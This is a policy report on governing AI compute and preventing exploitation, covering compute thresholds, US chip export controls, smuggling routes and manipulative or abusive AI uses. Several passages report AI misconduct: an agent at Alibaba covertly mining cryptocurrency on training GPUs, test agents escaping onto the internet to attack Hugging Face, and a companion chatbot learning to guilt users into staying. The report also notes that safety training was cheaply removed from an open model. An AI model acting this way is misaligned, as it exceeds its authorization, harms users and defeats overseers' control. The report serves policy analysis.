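# Preventing the misuse of computing power and human exploitation through AI governance

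## The two concerns and the points where they can be addressed

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions, company rules and technical measures that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Two of its concerns are the misuse of computing power and the exploitation of people. AI runs on specialised processors, and whoever controls enough of them can build or operate systems capable of great harm. AI also gives people new ways to exploit each other. For example, a man can make a fake nude photograph of a colleague, and a fraudster can imitate a relative's voice on the phone. Some systems may exploit people without anyone having planned it, as when a chatbot learns to keep a lonely user talking and paying.

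The two concerns overlap because every AI system needs computing power, but the amount varies enormously. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre, while a fake nude can be made on one consumer graphics card. A rule that works well for data centres may have no effect on consumer graphics cards, so anyone designing a control has to consider which harm it can address.

### Compute and its misuse

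People in the field call computing power "compute" and use the word loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three senses: the resources needed to develop and use AI, the number of calculations a processor can perform, and the hardware itself. For governance, the useful sense is the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is measured in total FLOP.

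A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training uses data to change the weights step by step until the model makes fewer mistakes. The first stage of training uses the most compute, taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers then refine the model with further training, which needs much less. Inference is running the finished model, for instance when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. The total for millions of users is still huge, and they cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload.

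Misuse of compute can mean using lawfully owned or rented chips for a harmful purpose, such as cracking passwords or generating sexual images of a neighbour.

Using computing power while barred from it is a different kind of misuse, because the use itself may be harmless. In October 2022, the United States prohibited selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI. A shipment smuggled to one of them broke that rule even if the buyer used the chips to train a weather model.

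Computing power can also be used without the owner's permission, as when an intruder breaks into a company's servers and runs jobs at its expense. Owners can expel intruders fairly easily once they notice them, as Sastry and colleagues point out, and unusual energy or compute use is one sign of an intrusion.

An AI system can also go beyond what anyone authorised it to do. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a case at the Chinese company Alibaba, where developers were training an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by running code and using other software. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged security violations coming from the developers' own servers. They suspected a break-in or a configuration error until they matched the firewall's timestamps with their logs and found that the agent had caused the violations. It had also diverted some of the graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency,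 and no prompt had asked for any of this. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts a larger incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the internet and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

These cases need different controls. Checking a customer's identity may stop the barred buyer, but it would not have helped at Alibaba, where the customer was legitimate but the job was not.

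### Exploitation by people and by AI systems

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. Unfairness matters most in this definition, since nobody condemns a chess player for attacking a weak defence. Both single transactions and the rules of whole institutions can be exploitative. Exploitation can also leave the victim better off. If a passer-by will save a drowning woman only for $100,000, she gains by agreeing, but many people would still say that he takes unfair advantage of her. Similarly, a user who agreed to an app's terms, or even enjoys the app, may still be exploited.

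For the design of controls it helps to separate four forms:

- Sexual exploitation includes trafficking, sexual images of children, and nudification, which means using AI to produce realistic nude or sexual images of a real person without consent. The European Union's ban on nudification apps became applicable on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.
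- Psychological exploitation works on loneliness, immaturity or dependence to steer what a person does. Germany's regulator, in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, gives an AI toy for children among its examples.
- Financial exploitation covers fraud, and also unfair terms that a seller presses on someone in distress.
- Exploitation at work runs from forced labour to unfair pay. It can occur in the making of AI too. Companies pay people to label training data and grade a model's answers, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of $5 billion for that market in 2023, with much of the work going to developing countries because wages are lower there. Low pay alone doesn't prove exploitation. The question is whether the terms are unfair.

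In many of these cases, a person such as a fraudster knowingly uses AI to exploit others, and the authorities can pursue him or take the tool away. Exploitation is harder to address when it comes from the system's own learned behaviour. Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to lengthen conversations. If making users feel guilty about leaving keeps them online, training will strengthen that behaviour, even though no engineer asked for it and no user is misusing the chatbot.

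Exploitation does not have to be intentional, according to the philosopher Benjamin Ferguson, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. It requires that one party gains unfairly from another and believes, or ought to have believed, that its gains wrong the other. Whether a chatbot has such beliefs hardly matters here, because the company collects the subscription fees. If the company's own records show users in distress, it ought to have known that its gains wrong them.

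European law reaches a similar result with less reliance on state of mind. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI practices even where nobody intended to manipulate, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. A related ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities. *The AI Act explained*, a guide by the law firm HOLLA, interprets "exploitation" in that ban as an objective, harmful use of a vulnerability, but only one that stems from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban would probably not protect a lonely adult who is not old, disabled or poor.

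### From the chip to the affected person

For example, the American company Nvidia designs an AI chip, a processor for the large parallel calculations that AI needs. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures it with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chip goes into a server in a data centre, which often belongs to a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power. A model developer rents the chip along with thousands of others to train a model. An app maker pays the developer for access and builds a photo editor on the model. A user uploads a picture of a classmate, and she is the person harmed.

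| Point in the chain | Can refuse | Can observe | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer and manufacturer | A sale, by choice or because a government forbids it | Orders and first buyers | Very little after delivery |
| Data-centre operator | Space, power and a network connection | Power draw and network traffic | The machine, by disconnecting it |
| Cloud provider | A customer or a large rental | Who pays, which chips run and when | The rental |
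| Model developer | Access to its own service | Requests and answers on that service | A request or an account |
| App maker | A user or a type of request | What users upload and receive | A feature or an account |
| Affected person | Only their own use of the app | The harm itself | Nothing directly; they can complain, report or sue |

Companies further down the table know more about what the computing power is used for. Nvidia cannot tell from an order that one of its chips will be used to alter a photograph of a schoolgirl. Data-centre operators know a little more. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* lists what operators can typically see of a customer's work: the number and type of chips, the hours of use and the volume of internet traffic. That may be enough to distinguish training from inference, but not a medical chatbot from an abusive one. The app maker can see the picture,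 but there are very many app makers and very few chip manufacturers, so a government that wants to act where the purpose is visible has far more companies to deal with.

The classmate is in the worst position. She has no account with any of these companies, never agreed to their terms, and may not learn about the image until other people have it.

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The user then needs no cloud provider or app maker, which shortens the chain to a graphics card from a shop, a downloaded file and the two people at the end. The developer cannot see the user's requests, and the model's safeguards are easier to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the developer also cannot recall the model.

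### Access controls, monitoring and use restrictions

The powers in the table fall into three groups. Access controls determine who may obtain chips, rented compute or a model. Compute monitoring tracks where chips are, who uses them and for what kind of work. Use restrictions forbid particular uses by anyone, through laws, contracts or technical safeguards.

Google Colab, a service on which students and hobbyists run code on Google's machines, provides everyday examples of access control, monitoring and use restrictions. Users of the free version get only heavily restricted access to graphics processors, and their sessions last at most 12 hours, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*. Google also runs an abuse detection system and declines to explain how it works, because that would help people get round it. According to the same page, Google forbids cryptocurrency mining, password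 cracking and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it fails.

In 2022 Google banned the creation of deepfakes (fake but realistic footage of real people) on the free version of Colab, as The Decoder's *Google Colab bans deepfake training* reported. Google enforced the ban through monitoring and the threat of lost access. One developer who tried to train a deepfake model got a warning that his code might be disallowed and that he could lose some of his access, according to TechRadar's *Google is cracking down hard on deepfakes*. Google may have acted as much to save money as for ethical reasons, since deepfake training used up a free resource.

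Google itself says that anyone who dislikes Colab's limits can connect the notebook to their own computer. This is a weak point because Google then no longer supplies the compute and so cannot withdraw it.

### Why compute attracts regulators

Much of the interest in the top of the chain comes from a February 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues. AI development needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Skilled people are hard to measure, and their civil liberties limit how far governments can control them. Chips are physical objects, and compute is the only one of the four inputs that the paper rates high on all of the following properties.

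Compute can be detected, at least in large quantities, but detecting it does not reveal what it is running. Amazon, for example, had announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A server with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 2,500 servers need about 25.5 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. A building that uses this much power is hard to hide, though an owner could put one underground at extra cost.

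Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by cutting its power if necessary, and a chip that is busy with one job has no capacity left for another. It is also quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections. Lawmakers can therefore set compute thresholds, which are amounts of computing power above which a legal duty applies.

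Few firms make this hardware. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors when the paper appeared, and TSMC had about 90% of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips in 2020. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer cannot quickly offer a way around rules that bind these companies.

Sastry and colleagues argue that punishing harmful uses, as the law does with most products, is not enough for AI. One copy of a trained model runs on so little compute that regulators would never find every copy, and some harms, such as a newly designed pathogen, spread far beyond the computer that helped to produce them. They would reserve compute controls for catastrophes, meaning harms so large that nobody could compensate for them afterwards, and they recommend exempting consumer hardware altogether. Heim and colleagues disclose that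 several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and say that suspicion on that account is healthy. Those ties don't change the facts about power draw and market share, but the choice of which harms deserve the strongest controls is more open to dispute.

The argument for compute controls was about large-scale AI from the start. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) says that these controls suit risks from a small number of compute-intensive models. Even for these models, the argument is weakening. Better algorithms reach a given level of ability with less compute each year, and by 2026 new methods of spreading training over many sites had made many projects less dependent on large central facilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The most capable models still come from the developers with the most chips, so the argument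 still largely holds for those models.

It does little to control a graphics card in someone's home. Nobody can detect that card from outside, its owner already has it, and a rule strict enough to cover it would also cover every gamer. Sastry and colleagues give two examples of how little hardware AI can require. An early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion could run, slowly, on a phone. Researchers also removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight chatbot from Meta, for $200 using a single graphics processor, after which it complied with the vast majority of harmful requests.

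## How much computing power each kind of harm needs

A compute-based control can reach a harm only if the wrongdoer still has to obtain at least the smallest amount of compute that the control covers. Training that someone else has already done does not count, so a fraudster who downloads a finished model needs only enough compute to run it. The calculations below rest on a few assumptions about speed, but the gaps between the compute needed and the compute covered are so wide that an error of five or ten times rarely changes the answer.

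### From a legal limit to a number of chips

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to data centres that give Chinese and certain other companies more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it 989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP. The limit equals about 758 H100s.

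To find out what 758 chips can train:

- At full speed they perform 758 × 989 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second.
- Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. At 40% utilisation, a reasonable assumption, they deliver about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second.
- A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in EU law, then takes 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 13 months.
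- A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California, takes more than ten years.

With 8-bit numbers, the chips can do twice as many operations per second. Their TPP stays the same, but the 13 months shrink to a little over six.

For scale, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists the training compute of four real models. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B come from their developers, and those for the two OpenAI models are estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI. The last column uses the rate of 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second worked out above.

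| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No | 4 months |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No | 2.2 years |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | 4 years |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No | 7 years |

A customer who stays just under the American limit could therefore repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about four months, but would need years to repeat GPT-5's. The limit slows a barred company down but doesn't stop it. It also restricts training more than use, because 758 chips can run many copies of a finished model.

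### What a fake image or a month of fraud needs

A fast gaming card can perform roughly 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If it generates an image in ten seconds, the image needs at most about 10^15 FLOP, one ten-billionth of the EU threshold. A much slower model that kept the card busy for ten minutes would still use less than 10^17 FLOP.

Fraud by text message takes more compute, because a fraudster sends many messages. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, or weight, for each token. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP per token. If a fraudster sends 10,000 messages a day for a month, and the model handles 500 tokens for each, including the victim's last reply and the answer to it, the total is 150 million tokens and 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP. This is about one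 four-millionth of the EU threshold. The gaming card would need under seven hours at full speed. Text generation rarely gets near full speed, because the card must keep fetching the model's parameters from memory, but even at 2% of full speed the work would take about two weeks.

The fraudster's model probably also fell below the threshold when its developer trained it. Training costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fourteenth of the EU figure.

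Removing Llama 2 Chat's safety training cost $200. At $2 an hour, that would buy about 100 hours on an H100, or 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

A business that exploits people needs more hardware than a lone fraudster, but the amount can still be small. A companion app with a million daily users, each exchanging 10,000 tokens a day with an 8-billion-parameter model, would need 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP a day. About 19 H100s running at a tenth of their full speed could supply that. A cloud provider could identify this customer but could not tell the app from a harmless one.

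Lawmakers would have to lower the thresholds a long way to cover the fraudster. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements, four of which give numbers. The strictest, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and would license or monitor it from 10^22, along with any group of 16 H100s. Even 10^22 is about 4,000 times the computing the fraudster uses in a month. Covering him would take a threshold near 10^18, which a gaming card can pass in three hours, and even that would be too high to cover the fake image.

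### The thresholds in force and the duties they trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models, if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, test it by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the European Commission and protect the model from theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable. Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the Commission's guidelines (hosted by PPC Land, 2025).

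These duties have applied since August 2025, but enforcement began a year later (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

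California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. If its annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 falls below 10^26, but one model above the threshold is enough to bring a developer under the law. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. A federal executive order also used 10^26 as a reporting threshold until President Trump revoked it.

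The effect of a compute threshold depends as much on which computation the law counts as on the number it sets. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points to a recital in the AI Act that counts computation used for anything meant to improve a model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The revoked American executive order didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted, so a developer could argue that only the main training run did.

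### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for risk, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that compute is the most suitable measure available because it correlates with capability and risk, outsiders can verify it, and developers can calculate it before training starts. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, therefore propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit the resources for pretraining, the long first stage of training.

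Verifying developers' compute use is possible in principle, but regulators have so far relied on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the EU, the United States and the UK had an independent technical way to check reported compute or detect undisclosed training runs.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training runs grow. The same paper reports that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, which is a tenfold increase in about 20 months. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. It had, however, listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note summarised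 in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

The growth in training compute is a reason to raise the threshold, since it now covers models that are no longer exceptional, but gains in efficiency are a reason to lower it. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two effects multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute needed in 2019 for the same result. The experiments used a millionth of the compute of a run at the EU threshold, so the exact factor may not hold at that scale.

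Whether a regulator should raise or lower a compute threshold over time depends on its purpose. If the aim is to watch the few most advanced developers, the threshold should rise as they use more compute. If the aim is to catch a particular dangerous ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, the threshold should fall, because the compute needed for that ability falls every year. At some point the lower threshold would cover hundreds of harmless models, and the regulator would do better to test for the ability directly.

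### Gains that do not need a bigger training run

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that a model's abilities depend mainly on its training. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe three ways people can get better results from a model after its training.

The most direct way to get better performance from a model is to use more compute when running it, by letting it reason at length or make many attempts. With one such method, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, performed about as well as OpenAI's larger reasoning model o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

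A person could do this on a home computer. An 8-billion-parameter model that makes 1,000 attempts at a problem, writing 2,000 tokens in each, uses 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP. The gaming card could do that in about an hour at a tenth of its full speed. The method also needs a way to recognise the right answer among the thousand, which is easy for a program that either runs or crashes but hard for a biology experiment.

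People can also build a better system around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Once someone publishes a method like this, others can copy it freely. The third source of gains is material the developer never had, such as a government's classified data. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would.

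Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which is subject to the existing rules, so they have an interest in where new duties fall. But they want to add to those rules rather than replace them. They also concede that most of the impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, so capability still depends heavily on the base model. They respond that as cheaper models improve, more people can reach a given dangerous level of capability, even if the best results still require the best model. This is a problem for anyone designing a threshold, because those additional people use models too small for it to cover.

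Developers can exploit the same gap deliberately. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that would need 10^26 FLOP of training to answer in one pass, but might need only 10^24 if it could make repeated attempts. None of the threshold regimes Ansari surveyed places any duty on inference. Developers can also stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or enlarging a trained one, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*.

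A developer could get around limits on hardware by splitting a training run between sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* simulates a developer who uses many small groups of chips, each below the level that Scher and colleagues would monitor. In the simulation, 101 such groups matched the training compute of GPT-4 and 625 matched that of Llama 3.1-405B. Over an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits per second, the work cost about three times as much as in one data centre. A well-funded state could pay that, but would find it harder to buy the chips for 625 sites unnoticed.

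Ansari asks whether governments could also regulate inference, and rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting it. Fifteen build on technology already in commercial use. None holds up against a capable state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. They also apply only to major commercial providers. Regulating inference could therefore close part of the gap for rented services, but it would not affect a fraudster who runs a model on their own graphics card.

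### A sudden improvement in pretraining

In November 2026, new data from OpenAI raised a further doubt about fixed thresholds. The data concerned pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the model is refined. Cotra and Denain (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models released since 2022 in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. The loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that its models gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and about 17% a year afterwards.

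Whether a threshold still works depends on why this happened. If OpenAI trained much larger models, compute still tracks ability and the threshold works as intended. If the company found better methods, a model of the same size is now more capable than lawmakers assumed. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests a mundane mix of both, in which OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used its spare compute. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend in the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. The blogger doubts that, but notes that the sample was small. The data cannot show which explanation is right, because they come from one company and do not separate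 compute from better methods.

Pretraining alone is also a poor guide to capability. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while its models became far more useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds that progress sped up on three of four measures when developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more compute at inference. The EU's count includes reinforcement learning before deployment, so its threshold misses less of this progress than a measure of pretraining alone would, but it leaves out the compute people use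 to run the model after deployment.

### A first filter, and what could replace it

Defenders of thresholds accept most of these criticisms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and says that it should not directly determine high-stakes decisions, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. The paper recommends using compute to select models for evaluation, then basing those decisions on capability tests and risk assessments. Ansari also keeps thresholds for initial screening.

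This reply is a good answer to the complaint that the law catches harmless models, since a harmless model can pass its evaluation at a modest cost. It is a weaker answer for dangerous models below the threshold, because a filter helps only if someone also checks the models it misses. In the EU, that depends on the Commission using its power to designate smaller models.

Capability tests would measure something much closer to the harm than compute is. *The Limits of Thresholds*, from the model developer Cohere, stresses that compute is neither capability nor risk. But testers can miss some of what a model can do, and the gains described above make that more likely. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for its absolute limit. A regulator could apply such tests to small models too. Testers can find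 out in an afternoon that an image generator readily undresses people in photographs, however much compute was used to train it.

Developer size is simpler to check because revenue appears in audited accounts. A duty on the whole company also covers capability gains made after training, for example by requiring a review before the company lets a model reason for longer. Goemans and colleagues warn that such duties can turn into paperwork, favour established companies and do little about open-weight models or scattered developers. A small firm selling a nudification app would fall below both a revenue threshold and a compute threshold.

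*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure. Companies would agree on limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss has an advantage over counting FLOP because it reflects better methods as well as more compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the data but objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems. Developers also divide text into tokens differently and use different data, so their losses are hard to compare. Inspectors cannot determine a model's loss from electricity use.

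These measures suit companies building powerful models. For harms that need less computing power, it is more useful to ask who can still refuse to take part, such as a developer releasing a model, an app store or a bank handling the payment. The table applies these calculations to both kinds of harm.

| Harm | Compute the wrongdoer needs | Controls that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new leading model for catastrophic misuse | 10^25 FLOP or more; thousands of chips for months | Chip export controls, customer checks, compute monitoring and threshold duties |
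| Training by a barred company on rented chips | About 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model like DeepSeek-V3; 758 H100s for four months | Customer checks and licences, if the company cannot split the work or stay below the limit |
| Searching for software vulnerabilities with an existing model | About 3 × 10^16 FLOP per problem with a small model; far more with a large one | Access rules and monitoring at commercial services; little on private hardware |
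| A companion app that exploits a million users | About 19 H100s | Consumer law, bans on manipulation and duties on the company; compute controls cannot tell it from a harmless app |
| Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model | About 10^20 FLOP; one chip for 100 hours | The developer's decision whether to release the weights |
| A month of scam messages | About 2 × 10^18 FLOP; one gaming card | Account rules at commercial services, checks by banks and phone networks, and criminal law |
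| One fake nude image | Less than 10^15 FLOP; one gaming card for seconds | Safeguards in models and apps, removal from platforms, and criminal law |
| Unfair pay or forced labour in data labelling | None | Labour law and checks on suppliers |

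## Controlling who can buy advanced chips, and checking where they go

A government that wants to prevent a large training run can start by blocking shipments of advanced chips from the country or its suppliers' factories. The United States does this through export law, which continues to apply to a chip after its first sale. If a distributor in Malaysia resells an American-designed chip to a barred buyer in China, the resale also breaks US law.

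### How export licensing works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences. A company that wants to ship AI servers abroad goes through these steps:

1. **Classify the product.** The exporter finds the entry for its product on the US control list. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers the computers that contain them. A TPP of 4,800 or more puts a chip on the list, and so do somewhat lower scores if the chip packs a lot of performance into a small area. The H100 scores 15,824.
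2. **Check the destination.** China, Hong Kong, Macau and a list of other countries require a licence. The buyer's headquarters count as well, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needs one even if the chips never leave Singapore.
3. **Check the buyer and the use.** BIS publishes an Entity List of organisations that need a licence wherever they are. The exporter also has to look for warning signs, such as a company founded last month that orders thousands of chips.
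4. **Apply for the licence.** BIS consults the departments of Defense, State and Energy. It can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, for example a ban on resale.
5. **Comply or face penalties.** A deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. In a civil case, BIS doesn't have to prove intent. It can demand more than $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and can bar the company from exporting.

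The gaming card from the earlier calculations has a TPP of about 1,600, a third of the threshold, so export licensing does not cover it. For larger purchases, the check on the buyer is the weakest part of the controls, because exporters rely heavily on what buyers tell them.

### From refusal to sales on conditions

The October 2022 rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the computing speed for AI but had slower connections. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the connection test and switched to total processing performance (TPP), a measure that covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,400.

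In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control sales of advanced chips worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy fairly freely. Countries in the middle tier faced limits that they could ease by meeting conditions, and China and others in the lowest tier were barred from buying, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule.

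The US government has since moved towards allowing chip sales to China on conditions. It stopped H20 sales in April 2025, then allowed them again in a deal under which Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales in China. An analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) discussed the deal as an example of softening controls in exchange for money. In January 2026, BIS began to consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000. This threshold includes the H200, which computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory, but excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The January terms also required independent testing in the United States and limited sales to China to half the volume sold in the United States. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026),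 H200s could still go to China case by case in December.

China now also limits the legal trade. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong and that Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, that many could repeat GPT-5's training in a little over six months.

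One argument for selling advanced American chips to China is that Chinese companies will keep relying on them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that the policy did not appear to be changing China's effort to build its own chips.

### How chips reach barred buyers

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, as *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts.

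Diversion usually begins with a lawful sale. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explained the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A distributor or shell company in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of chips, while others contain 10,000 and go straight into a data centre.

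In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three likely routes for advanced chips. She investigated purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer that US officials were already examining.

Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in a chip export case in October 2025. According to the US Justice Department, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide the contents and recipients. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

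US authorities have also hidden trackers in suspect shipments, usually in the packaging and at least once inside the servers, as I-Connect007 reported in 2025. Smugglers told reporters that they search for the trackers.

### How many chips

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, a CSET interview from October 2026, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and adding up the chips in those schemes gives a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) built statistical models to estimate the total, including undetected smuggling.

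The estimated total depends mostly on how much smuggling goes undetected. The true total is twice the known amount if half of all smuggling stays hidden, and ten times the known amount if 90% does. Because the same evidence can support totals that differ by a factor of five, the 450,000 figure is best read as a rough indication of scale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for chip tracking, cites a separate estimate of 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, for 2024 alone.

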